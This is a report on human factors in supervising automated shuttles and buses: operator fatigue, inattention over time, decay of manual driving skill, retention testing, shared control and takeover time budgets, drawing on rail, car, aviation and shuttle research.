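Rail experiments show that automation is not the only cause of fatigue. Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), in *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, measured fatigue in 26 train drivers during two hours in a simulator. Fatigue rose significantly over time, but they found no difference between manual and automated driving. Two hours of fairly uneventful driving may be tiring whether or not the driver controls the speed. A manager who shortens shifts only for automated services could therefore overlook fatigue on conventional ones.

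The type of automation may still matter. Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp (2019), in *Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation*, compared groups from a sample of 32 train drivers, also over two hours. Those working with an intermediate grade of automation reported more fatigue than those working with a high grade, who monitored trains remotely and drove them manually when prompted. The remote group also reported a higher workload. Occasional manual driving may have kept them more alert, although their job and workplace also differed from the other group's.

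The usual explanation for underload is that people give a task only as much attention as it seems to need. *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* (Robinson, Waters and colleagues, 2015) describes a theory that a person's total available attention shrinks when the task is easy. Under this theory, an operator on a quiet street would have less attention to draw on when a child runs into the road than an operator on a busy street.

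An experiment on real highways in Utah complicates this account. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation, and reported the work in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. The participants drove private cars with the automation on and off while doing the detection response task, in which slower responses suggest less spare attention. They then took the car home, commuted in it for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

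| Road | Mode | Mean response before | Mean response after 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, busy highway | Manual | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Straight, busy highway | Level 2 | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Winding mountain highway | Manual | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| Winding mountain highway | Level 2 | 483 ms | 479 ms |

Supervising the car apparently demanded more attention than driving it. With practice, the difference fell from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight road, but only from 48 to 45 on the winding one. Brain recordings showed no difference between manual and automated driving. A researcher was in the car throughout, which may have discouraged mind-wandering.

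The result does not rule out underload on a shuttle. The Utah drivers had good reason to watch the system, because it was new to them and they were travelling at highway speeds. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024), by contrast, reports a test-track experiment in which fatigue and underload were more pronounced at Level 3.

The Utah results from before the practice period are probably the better guide to a new operator, or to anyone on a complicated route. These operators may be working hard even if they never touch the controls, and will need rest. The later results on the straight road are closer to what an experienced operator faces on a quiet loop, where effort may fall as the vehicle becomes familiar. The Utah results probably understate this change, because a shuttle operator repeats the same few kilometres several times an hour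 for months. An operator who intervenes 30 times an hour, as operators did in Hamburg, also has much less opportunity to become underloaded than one whose shuttle needs help once a day.

### How behaviour changes over weeks and months

No study appears to have tracked shuttle operators' attention from their first week. The closest evidence comes from private cars. In 2024, 45 people took part in two simulator experiments in which a Level 2 car drove them along an urban commuting route. Each person made five 25-minute drives over 9 to 13 days. The car handled traffic lights, pedestrians and narrow streets, and a camera system warned drivers who looked away from the road for too long.

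For 22 of the participants, the automation worked perfectly until the last drive. On every drive, the other 23 met five situations the automation could not handle, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain, and each time the car gave them four seconds' warning to take over. Near the end of the last drive, the car failed without warning for both groups. It did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and continued towards a construction barrier, which it would reach in just under six seconds if nobody intervened.

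| Response to the failure | No earlier limits (22 people) | Announced limits on every drive (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

The barrier was easy to see, so an attentive driver should have had no trouble stopping. But the experiments do not prove that repeated use caused the late responses, because nobody faced the failure on the first drive, and some people might have reacted just as late then. The direct evidence that drivers changed with repeated use is weaker. Among those whose car had worked perfectly, long glances away from the road seemed to become more common over the first four drives, but the researchers did not test this trend statistically. The total share of time spent looking away stayed at about 20%.

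Field trials provide stronger evidence that habits change. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), published by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, followed three groups of 10, 10 and 9 drivers for four weeks. While using Level 2 automation, two groups were more likely to be distracted or to take both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did so often from the start. The researchers suspect these drivers spent a lot of time on roads where the system worked well.

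In Utah, drivers also took up more secondary tasks over the weeks. Warnings from the automation increased too, which Strayer and colleagues take as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. But secondary tasks also increased in manual driving, perhaps because drivers had become more comfortable in an unfamiliar car. A manager who sees operators using their phones more after three months should therefore check whether they do the same on conventional buses before blaming the shuttle.

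Some people become inattentive much faster. In 2012 and 2013, the Google project that later became the robotaxi company Waymo let employees supervise an early system on freeways after two hours of training. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, reports that all of them had shown clear inattention by the end and some had fallen asleep, although they knew that cameras were recording them. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes and 11% of those under 15 minutes. Longer sessions leave more time for a lapse, which could account for much of the difference even if people did not become less careful as the session went on. If the risk were a constant 11% per quarter of an hour, 37% of one-hour sessions would include a lapse.

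Shuttle operators are trained employees and have more to lose than volunteers if they are careless. But they have far more time to adapt. At three laps an hour, an operator in Linköping completes as many trips in two hours as the simulator drivers did in nearly two weeks.

### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Breaks are the most reasonable response to fatigue, though the evidence does not establish an ideal interval. In Linköping, sleepiness rose within each recorded hour but was not significantly higher in the last hour than in the first. Breaks between those hours may have helped, but this can't be confirmed because no group worked without them. Rotating operators between the shuttle and a city bus also gives them active driving to do. All eight Linköping operators rotated this way, so there is no comparison group for rotation either. Changing seats or tasks about once an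 hour is a cautious starting point, and a company can shorten the interval if its operators' sleepiness ratings rise sooner.

The evidence on rest between shifts comes from conventional buses. Ahlström and colleagues cite research on London bus drivers, who were more likely to be sleepy at work if they had less than 11 hours off between shifts or worked six or more days without a rest day. These limits are easy to build into a rota and make sense for shuttle operators too.

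**Gaze monitoring.** The cameras in the urban simulator experiments followed current regulatory requirements and warned drivers after they looked away for five seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within 30 seconds. They did not prevent the late responses. On a shuttle, such a system would also miss the main problem found in Linköping, because it would never warn an operator who stares straight ahead through a junction but might warn one who turns to check for cyclists. A useful system would need to account for which directions the operator should check at each location.

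Researchers do not yet agree on which signals fatigue sensors should use. Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, tested 14 train drivers in a simulator and six on real trains, before and after a tiring one-hour memory task. Heart rate variability and breathing rate changed consistently in both settings, but blink duration did not. Blinks and heart rate variability showed the opposite pattern in Linköping. The memory task may explain the difference, because it is demanding in a way that watching a quiet street is not.

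It is uncertain even whether heart rate variability rises or falls with fatigue. *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers* (Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary of the simulator results, predicts a rise and reports a fall, yet states that all measures changed as expected. A company should not rely on such a sensor alone to decide whether someone can continue working. *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives* (2026) says only that driver monitoring could help.

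Many train cabs have an older type of device, a pedal or button that the driver must operate regularly to show that they are awake. According to research cited by Bosch and colleagues, drivers can learn to do this so automatically that they continue when they are no longer paying attention. Requiring a shuttle operator to press a button every minute would probably have the same problem.

**Prompts.** Asking people questions about their task can make them feel more alert, but there is little evidence that it improves safety. Robinson and colleagues had ten train drivers complete two simulator drives. In one, an experimenter asked job-related questions at fixed intervals. With the questions, drivers became sleepy later and reported more effort, but the researchers found no difference in speed control or reactions to events. The simulator recorded reactions only roughly, and ten drivers are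 too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Waymo's framework uses spoken prompts when an operator has had little to do for a while, and the operator may ignore them if safety requires it. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is short-lived. On a shuttle, prompts should come on quiet stretches and be questions about the street, such as which road user is most likely to cross next. A question about the timetable might make the operator more alert but would draw their attention away from the traffic.

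**Planned exposure to system limits.** The simulator drivers who had experienced announced limits trusted the automation less and reacted faster to the final failure, a statistically significant difference in reaction time. This is promising, but the two groups took part months apart, and the drivers exposed to the limits had also had 25 practice takeovers. Practice may have helped them as much as better attention did. They also looked at the instrument panel more, which could be a disadvantage on a shuttle where the operator needs to look outside.

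A shuttle company can give its operators similar experience in a simulator or on a track, using problems its own vehicles have had. The sessions should include failures without a warning, so that operators do not learn to wait for one. Repeating the sessions every few months would make more sense than a single day of initial training, because the trust that needs correcting grows after operators start work. How long the benefit lasts is unknown.

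**Fatigue management programmes.** Waymo combines twenty measures, including training, sleepiness surveys, cameras, human observers, prompts and flexible schedules. In the surveys, operators who rate their sleepiness at 6 or more on the Karolinska scale are advised to consider a break and then rate it again. If an operator misses two prompts, support staff may intervene. Favaro and colleagues do not report whether the programme reduced errors or crashes, so it is mainly useful to other companies as a list of measures that a large company found workable.

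Waymo found that a second operator in the next seat could not see the driver's face clearly and was reluctant to report a friend. Operators timed their breaks to suit each other, and each assumed they were fine until the other said something. A second person who looks after passengers may free a shuttle operator to watch the road, but the company should not count on that person to notice fatigue.

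### What to track and when to act

A manager needs some measures that lead to action the same day and others that reveal slow changes. In the table below, the rating of 6 comes from Waymo's framework, and the limits for rest periods come from the London research. The other triggers are suggestions that a company should adjust for its own route.

| What to track | When | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
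| Sleepiness rating | Before the shift and at each break | 6 | Take a break and rate again, then move to other work if there is no improvement |
| Sleepiness rating | Before the shift and at each break | 7 or more | Stop supervising the shuttle that day |
| Sleep before the shift | Before the shift | Less than six hours | Bring the first break forward and ask for an extra rating |
| Rest between shifts | When planning the rota | Less than 11 hours, or a sixth day in a row | Change the rota |
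| Required glances | After one month, after three months, then every three months | Four misses in the same direction in 12 passes | Review the video with the operator and practise at that location |
| Shuttle errors | After every event | The operator had time to react but did not | No solo shifts until a review and a simulator test |

Companies should not automatically send operators home after a night of short sleep. In Linköping, sending home everyone who had slept less than six hours would have meant losing more than a quarter of the shifts, nearly all of which ended without high sleepiness.

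The trigger for glances is four or more misses of a particular glance in 12 passes. If the company accepts that a careful operator will miss the glance on 10% of passes, that operator has about a 3% chance of reaching the trigger. An operator who misses it on 38% of passes, the average for glances to the right in Linköping, has a 73% chance. With six passes and a trigger of three misses, that 73% would fall to 41%. Twelve passes take about four hours on a route like the one in Linköping, which is manageable every few months but too much for every shift.

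The manager should also compare operators with each other. If one person rarely checks the right-hand side at a junction, coaching makes sense. If nearly everyone skips the same check, as happened with the rear view at the Linköping intersection, the cause may be a badly placed mirror, a crowded cabin or a display that draws attention at the wrong moment. The company should then change the vehicle or the procedure before retraining anyone.

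## Finding and preventing loss of driving skill

An operator may notice in good time that a parked van is blocking the lane and still scrape it while driving around it manually. Lack of practice is the obvious explanation, but other possible causes call for different responses.

A carry-over effect is a short-lived change in manual driving immediately after a period of automated driving, and it can affect even someone who drove manually the day before. Skill decay is the loss of a learned ability over weeks, months or years without practice. An operator who trained only on automated vehicles may never have acquired the skill, in which case a refresher would not be enough. Other operators can still drive well but have lost confidence, and may hesitate to take over.

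| Problem | What a company would see | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over effect | Different driving just after an automated trip, back to normal within minutes | A slow, cautious start after each takeover |
| Skill decay | A worse result than the operator's own earlier one, even before the first automated trip of the day | Regular practice |
| Skill never acquired | A poor result at the end of initial training | Full training in manual driving |
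| Lost confidence | Normal results, but growing reluctance to drive by hand | Practice with feedback on the results |

There appears to be no long-term study of shuttle operators' manual driving skill. The evidence comes from private cars, aviation and laboratory tasks, and applies to shuttles only by analogy.

### Carry-over effects

A German simulator experiment published in 2014 gives clear evidence of a carry-over effect in private cars. Nineteen people drove manually behind another car for 12 kilometres, at a distance they chose. The automation then drove for 33 kilometres at 100 km/h, 0.3 seconds (8 metres) behind the other car, before the participants drove manually for another 12 kilometres. A control group of 22 people drove manually throughout.

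The average gap fell from 2.7 seconds before the automated stretch to 2.1 seconds after it, or from 75 to 58 metres at 100 km/h. It then widened steadily and returned to about its earlier level after 10 kilometres, or six minutes. The control group did not start following more closely, so time at the wheel is an unlikely explanation. Participants also weaved more within their lane after the automated stretch, but so did the control group, which suggests the long drive caused the weaving. The control group took part later and at a different university, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

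The researchers suggested that drivers may have left shorter gaps because their sense of distance had adjusted to the convoy, or because they had learned that following closely did no harm. In both cases, the effect depends on how the automation drives. A shuttle that passes parked cars slowly could leave its operator more cautious. In British experiments that Calvert and colleagues reviewed, people drove more slowly for up to 55 seconds after taking over.

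*Automation Aftereffects*, which describes a test-track experiment with 17 drivers, notes that simulator studies have found slower responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after automated driving. These effects seemed worse after longer periods of automation, but it was not known how far they applied to real roads.

Even a brief carry-over effect from automated driving could matter on a shuttle. At the RealLabHH service in Hamburg, interventions lasted less than 8 seconds on average, so an effect lasting one minute would outlast most of them. Monthly practice would probably not prevent this effect, because it comes from the automated trip just before the takeover.

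### Which skills fade first

Driving a shuttle by hand involves at least four abilities: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, knowing the route and carrying out fault procedures. Studies of other tasks suggest that these abilities fade at different rates.

In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead despite disturbances. De Winter and colleagues replotted the results for 120 participants who returned after one or two years without practice. These participants performed worse at first than they had at the end of training, but recovered within about 15 minutes. Controlling a vehicle is a similar task, in which a person continuously corrects small errors.

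*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which pilots trained to proficiency, stopped flying and were tested four months later. They could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at the mental tasks of recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

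Casner and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots mostly flew well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 10% of the time when flying by hand and 2% of the time with the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. During an aborted landing, which is much busier than the arrival, the rate of speed errors reached 38% in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

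The pilots did worse when navigating without the flight computer. All of them had learned to do this in their original training, but none still practised it. Only one completed the flight without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also disabled the warnings for instrument failures and introduced three faults. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong. But when the altimeter was faulty, only 69% compared it with another, and 75% strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

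These results do not prove that automation caused the loss, because there was no comparison group of pilots who flew without it and no earlier test of the same pilots. However, pilots who more often reported thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following the automation's work closely may help preserve the skill, although pilots whose minds wander might make more errors anyway. A shuttle operator could follow the automation by deciding at each junction what they would do if they were driving.

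Research on other skills shows a similar pattern. A meta-analysis of 189 results from 53 articles found that people without practice lost less skill at physical tasks than at cognitive ones. After more than a year without practice, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a typical person would then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. This figure is only a rough guide. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a later meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews used relatively few studies, most of them covering short gaps in practice.

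The table applies this evidence to a shuttle, starting with the ability that should fade fastest.

| Ability | Shuttle example | Expected decay | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault procedures | Restarting after a sensor fault, with the steps in the right order | Fast, perhaps within months | Controlled aviation study and laboratory research |
| Route knowledge | Following a diversion and knowing where the shuttle can stop | Slow on the daily route, faster on diversions | Pilots' navigation errors |
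| Hazard anticipation | Expecting a child to appear from behind a van | Uncertain, and probably dependent on whether the operator keeps looking | Missed glances in Linköping, but no retention test |
| Vehicle control | Steering through a narrow gap | Slow if the operator learned it thoroughly | Controlled aviation study and laboratory research |

The condition in the last row matters on a shuttle without a steering wheel. A former bus driver may have steered with a wheel for 17 years but with a joystick for only a few days, so joystick skill could fade much sooner. Casner and colleagues similarly warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots receive less initial training in hand flying.

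Railways treat some of these abilities as needing upkeep. In December 2025, RSSB, the British rail safety body, held a webinar on train drivers' competence that covered route knowledge and the return to safety-critical work after a long absence. A shuttle company could apply the same idea to an operator returning from parental leave, who may have forgotten some diversions and missed changes to others.

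### What car drivers report and what tests show

The longitudinal experiments on private cars have not found skill decay, but they were poorly suited to finding it. In the US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022), 48 people drove in a simulator four times over about two weeks. Some had automatic speed control, some had lane-keeping assistance, some had both, and a control group had neither. In the first and last sessions, a deer ran or a barrel rolled across the road.

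The crash rate did not change significantly between these sessions. It fell from 100% to 67% among drivers with both systems and rose from 75% to 92% among those with lane-keeping alone, but each group had only 12 people, so a few drivers account for these changes. More than 80% of participants hit the deer or the barrel, and events this difficult do not distinguish well between better and worse drivers. The assistance also stayed on in the last session, so the experiment could not show how people would have driven without it.

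In Utah, Strayer and colleagues tested drivers before and after several weeks with a Level 2 car and found that manual driving had not become noticeably more demanding. But the participants also drove manually during those weeks, and the detection response task the researchers used measured spare attention rather than the quality of driving.

Interviews cover longer periods but rely on what people notice about themselves. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone. Those who described weaker skills were mostly talking about parking. One man said that when a garage lent him and his wife a car without a camera, she could not reverse park as well as she used to.

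Other accounts in the same interviews are less clearly about lost skill. One participant nearly reversed into a pole after forgetting that their son's car had no parking sensors, but may still have been able to park without them. Another had come to assume that no vehicle was alongside unless the blind-spot indicator lit up, and so had lost the habit of checking. For a shuttle operator, that habit may matter more than steering skill. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios did not measure anyone's driving or report how many participants described a decline, so the interviews are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how common the problem is.

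One of the Australian drivers thought that novices should learn without assistance so that they would know what to do when it was missing. Bainbridge had much the same concern about plant operators who had never worked manually. A company that recruits people without bus experience would face this problem from the first day, however often it schedules refreshers.

Lost confidence appears most clearly in interviews with Tesla owners. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, one owner reported feeling very uncomfortable whenever they had to take over, although they used to be comfortable driving. Another was so frightened when driving a friend's ordinary car that they felt unable to take their eyes off the road. That driver may have been safer than usual for an hour or two, but a shuttle operator with the same fear might wait too long before taking over. A test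 of steering alone would not reveal this problem.

### A retention test for shuttle operators

A company can measure skill loss among its own staff without waiting for better research. The following test suits a service with ten operators. The numbers are illustrative, and the company would need to adapt them to its vehicle and route.

After operators have finished training and their results have stopped improving, each takes the test twice, on different days. The second run is the baseline. Anyone who fails at this stage needs more training, because they have not yet acquired the skill.

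| Ability | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle control | On a closed course, stop at a painted line six times and drive through a narrow gap six times | Average stopping error of 50 cm or less, and no contact |
| Hazard anticipation | Watch 12 street videos and name each hazard before it develops | 9 of 12 |
| Route knowledge | Describe two diversions and the safe stopping places on each | No unsuitable road or stopping place |
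| Fault procedures | Deal with a simulated fault in ten steps, using only the documents carried on board | 9 of 10, with no safety-critical step missed |

The pass marks should reflect what the job requires. If the company compared operators only with each other, it would not notice a decline that affected them all. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, used a standard based on job requirements and found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the level required for their licence.

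The company also has to know how much results vary by chance. Suppose the differences in the ten operators' stopping errors between their two early runs have a standard deviation of 8 cm. If skill does not change, about 95% of later differences should lie within 1.96 × 8, or roughly 16 cm, of zero. If an operator's error increases by more than that, their skill has probably declined.

Retests take place every three months. This cautious interval is based on aviation, where pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated after four months without flying. The aviation rules that Casner and colleagues describe allow pilots at most six months of inactivity before they fly on instruments. The table shows how one operator's results might develop.

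| Measure | Baseline | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stopping error | 20 cm | 29 cm | 44 cm |
| Hazards named | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Route knowledge | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fault steps correct | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10, parking brake forgotten |

At three months, the stopping error has risen by 9 cm, which could easily be chance. At six months, it has risen by 24 cm. The operator still passes but has probably lost some skill. The operator clearly fails on fault procedures.

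A simple rule tells the manager what to do:

- Below a pass mark: no solo shifts until the operator has retrained and passed a new version of the test.
- Above the pass mark but with a drop too large for chance: a practice session within two weeks and a retest after a month.
- The same decline in three or more operators: more frequent practice for everyone.

Retesting ten operators four times a year gives 40 comparisons for stopping error. About 2.5% of them would show a large increase by chance, so the company should expect about one false alarm a year. An unnecessary practice session is worth accepting to catch a real decline early.

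Operators should have no warm-up before the scored run, because they won't have one when they take over in service. The laboratory participants needed only about 15 minutes to recover their skill after a year or more without practice, so a test that averaged their whole session would have hidden much of the loss. Operators who score poorly should repeat the run until they reach their baseline again. The number of repeats also shows how much practice they need.

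Testing at different times helps to separate the possible causes. A test at the start of a shift measures skill without any carry-over from an automated trip. On another day, the operator could repeat the driving part immediately after half an hour in automated mode, and the difference between the two results would estimate the carry-over. Operators could also predict their stopping error before the test. Someone who expects to miss the line by a metre but stops within 20 cm lacks confidence.

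Each retest also gives operators practice, so the results will show less decay than would occur without testing. The company could roughly estimate the effect of this practice by having half of the operators skip the vehicle-control test at three months. All operators should still take the fault-procedure test, because those skills are expected to decay faster and an error could be more serious.

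### Keeping skills in practice

Operators need less extra practice if they already drive manually often. In Hamburg, HEAT's operators spent almost 11 minutes an hour in manual mode, often steering round parked vehicles, and probably needed no extra steering practice. RealLabHH's operators spent less than 4 minutes an hour in manual mode, and many of their interventions were only clearances, so they may have needed some. More reliable automation would reduce this practice further. Calvert and colleagues consider skill loss over months and years a risk particularly in commercial services, which have longer shifts than trials and should have better vehicles.

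Scheduled manual driving gives operators practice with the real controls, and it should include decisions as well as hand movements. Of the 16 airline pilots studied by Casner and colleagues, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but with a display still showing them how to steer. Only two at least sometimes practised without this display as well. The researchers thought following the display was probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. Steering a shuttle along a path drawn on its screen would have the same weakness. An operator learns more by judging the width of a gap, choosing a path through it and deciding when to go.

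Mixed duties give operators much more driving time. The Linköping operators spent 60% of their working days on shuttles and the rest on city buses or trams. Driving a bus should maintain steering and hazard anticipation skills, at little extra cost if the company already needs bus drivers. It won't maintain joystick skills or knowledge of shuttle faults, and driving a tram gives no steering practice. Nobody has compared the manual skills of operators who rotate and those who don't.

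Simulators are better suited to faults and hazards that are too rare or dangerous to practise on the street. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain the cognitive skills of flying. But pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in regular training handled the three faults in their experiment no better than pilots who had not. The researchers suspected that airlines kept using the same few failures in training. A shuttle operator who restarts the same blocked sensor every quarter may learn that exercise without getting better at diagnosis. The instructor should vary the faults and present only the symptoms, such as a shuttle that pulls slightly to one side.

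A service with little everyday manual driving could reasonably start by combining these remedies. Operators could practise with the real controls for 15 to 20 minutes a month, and spend an hour in the simulator every three months on two unfamiliar faults and a diversion. Anyone away for three months would take the retention test before working alone. No study has established the right amount of practice for shuttles, so the company should adjust the schedule based on its test results. Remote drivers would need a separate programme because they drive from camera images.

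### Would shared control preserve skill?

Sharing control could, in theory, make some of this practice unnecessary, because the operator steers continuously alongside the automation instead of trading control with it.

In the debate set out by de Winter and colleagues, Abbink expects shared control to reduce skill loss because drivers remain continuously engaged. He cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing control stayed on the road, while those who had handed over the steering recovered too late. The experiment provides good evidence that shared control helped drivers respond to the failure, but little evidence about their skill after a year.

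De Winter argues that shared control may itself weaken skill. Studies of motor learning have found that physically guiding people's movements does not help them learn and may hinder learning. Drivers would also have to switch between an assisted wheel and an ordinary one that feels different, so he thinks the long-term effects could be worse than with traded control. He calls it speculative to claim that shared control causes less deskilling, but he has no long-term comparison to support his own prediction either.

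More broadly, he objects that a person who shares the steering can also make mistakes. He uses a simulator study of emergency steering to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation acted correctly in 99% of them. He estimates 10 collisions if the automation steered with the wheel disconnected from the driver, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. In another simulator study, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with shared steering and 105.7 km/h without it. The higher speed could offset some of the safety benefit.

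Abbink is less optimistic about the automation, arguing that it will reach its limits more often on the road than in aviation and that drivers will have much less time to respond. As long as drivers are responsible for correcting errors, he wants them to feel what the automation is doing. Once the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to accept responsibility, he considers traded control the best solution.

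The third author, Petermeijer, proposes a compromise based on how much time the driver has. Traded control works well if the automation can give plenty of warning, but in urban driving nobody knows in advance how much time there will be, so he recommends either shared control or traded control with the driver's hands near the wheel. He expects shared control to become unsuitable in dense, mixed city-centre traffic, where the driver would have to steer alone. On a test track, he and others compared the two approaches as a car passed close to a parked vehicle. Drivers preferred shared control, although they had to push against the wheel to correct the automation. He warns that after long use a driver might keep both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

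Shared control may therefore be worth testing on a full-size bus as a way to make corrections faster. It is a weaker remedy for skill loss, even if Abbink is right about its effect on steering, because steering seems to be among the abilities drivers lose most slowly and sharing it gives them no practice in handling faults or diversions.

### The risk of practising by hand

If the automation drives more safely than a person, every trip driven by hand for practice adds some risk. The airline pilots missed their assigned speed on 8% of occasions with the autopilot and 23% when they flew by hand with the steering display. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not show that manual practice is free of risk. Metros have also had accidents with trains in manual mode.

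A company can compare the risk of manual practice with its benefit. Suppose manual driving causes one more collision per 100,000 kilometres than automated driving, and each operator practises for 60 kilometres a year. Practice then adds 0.0006 collisions per operator each year. If the operator also makes 200 unplanned takeovers a year, practice prevents as many collisions as it adds when it reduces the chance of a collision in each takeover by 3 in a million. With only 10 takeovers a year, the reduction would have to be 60 in a million. A company could replace these invented figures with estimates from its own logs. Collisions may be too rare to analyse, so it could also count scrapes and hard braking.

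The calculation also shows that better automation makes practice on public roads harder to justify. Operators take over less often, so they get less everyday practice, but there are also fewer takeovers in which extra practice could prevent a collision. Serious emergencies can still occur, so operators still need practice, but in safer conditions. They can practise steering through narrow gaps at the depot, dealing with faults in a simulator, and driving the route in an empty shuttle at quiet times. Manual driving with passengers on board can then be limited to trips that need it.

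## Taking over when a shuttle or bus fails

In a takeover, a person takes control from the automation, either at the system's request or by their own decision. The operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide whether to stop or steer, reach the control and act. Even an operator who has practised steering through narrow gaps may hit an obstacle if most of the available time has gone before they touch a control. Once the danger is over, the operator has to confirm which mode the vehicle is in and hand control back to the automation.

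### From noticing to handing back

Suppose a ladder sticks out from the back of a parked van and a shuttle's sensors miss it. The first sign is that the shuttle doesn't slow as it normally would. The operator has to work out whether the shuttle has missed the ladder or is going to brake late. If the shuttle has always stopped in time on that route, the operator is more comfortable assuming it will brake late.

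Stopping is usually quicker than steering because the operator doesn't have to check the next lane first. On a shuttle with a handheld controller, the operator also has to switch to manual mode before steering, but can press a stop button without switching. How quickly they can press it depends on where their hand is.

The table gives a time budget for a shuttle at 13 km/h, the usual speed in Linköping, and a bus at 40 km/h. The times are illustrative, and both vehicles brake at 2.5 metres per second squared.

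| Step | Time | Distance at 13 km/h | Distance at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the vehicle is not slowing | 1 second | 3.6 m | 11.1 m |
| Understand why, and decide to stop | 1 second | 3.6 m | 11.1 m |
| Reach and press the control, and wait for the brakes to respond | 1 second | 3.6 m | 11.1 m |
| Brake to a standstill | 1.4 or 4.4 seconds | 2.6 m | 24.7 m |
| Total | 4.4 or 7.4 seconds | 13.4 m | 58.0 m |

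Each further second of delay adds 3.6 metres to the shuttle's stopping distance and 11.1 metres to the bus's. In the CityMobil experiment, automation delayed drivers' braking by 1.5 seconds, which would add 5.4 metres for the shuttle and 16.7 for the bus. An operator who expects trouble and already has a hand on the button might need only one second before the brakes respond. The shuttle would then stop in 6.2 metres and the bus in 35.8. Even this well-prepared bus operator needs far more road than the slow-reacting shuttle operator in the table, so a low speed protects people better than quick reactions do.

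After the vehicle has stopped, the operator has time to think, but a mistake about the mode can cause a second incident. Some controls limit the effects of such a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019) describes the handheld controller of a Navya shuttle. Pressing an "operator presence" button switched the shuttle to manual mode, and releasing the control button applied the emergency brake. An operator who let go, wrongly believing the automation was driving, would therefore stop the shuttle. Returning to automatic mode required two buttons, which made an accidental return less likely.

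Handing back control should take as much care as taking over. The operator makes sure the shuttle is on its programmed path, then makes the same checks as when clearing a junction. After switching modes, they read the display before letting go of the controls.

### Announced and silent failures

In an announced failure, the automation detects a problem and alerts the operator. The alarm saves the operator the first second in the table, but they still have to understand the situation and act. Counting that time, the shuttle needs 9.8 metres to stop from 13 km/h, and the bus needs 46.9 metres from 40 km/h. The alarm must therefore come at least 2.7 seconds before the shuttle would reach the hazard, or 4.2 seconds before the bus would. If the system can't give that much warning, it should start braking automatically.

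A silent failure comes without an alarm, and sometimes the automation itself causes it. During a trial in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, on 29 August 2025, a bus was driving itself at about 20 km/h with a driver on board when it suddenly turned left. It hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h, and three of the 15 people on board had minor injuries.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025) gives three technical causes of an automated bus collision in Hachioji. The system used an old target position that it should have ignored, it turned the steering abruptly, and its collision avoidance did not operate. Investigators traced the first fault to a design flaw that had existed since development, and reproduced it in simulation.

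A driver has very little time to correct a swerve like this. If the bus begins to follow a curve with a 10-metre radius at 20 km/h, it is 20 centimetres off its line after 0.4 seconds and 1.5 metres off after one second. A driver who takes a second to respond may already be leaving the lane. If the software limits the curve to a 40-metre radius at that speed, the bus takes two seconds to move 1.5 metres sideways.

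In December, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government proposed a limit on sudden steering and a collision avoidance function that works independently of the main system. It also called for advance training of the "fail-safe driver" who supervises the bus. Training may help with slower failures, but the technical changes probably matter more for this one. An independent system could also sound an alarm to alert the driver to a failure that would otherwise be silent.

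The incident at the Punggol crossing on 5 November 2026 may have given the operator more opportunity to anticipate the hazard. AsiaOne describes a video of a woman and a girl waiting at the crossing. About five seconds after their light turned green, the girl started to cross alone while a Grab shuttle was turning left. The crossing had been clear when the shuttle began its turn. The girl was looking back to wave goodbye, and the woman came forward to hold her.

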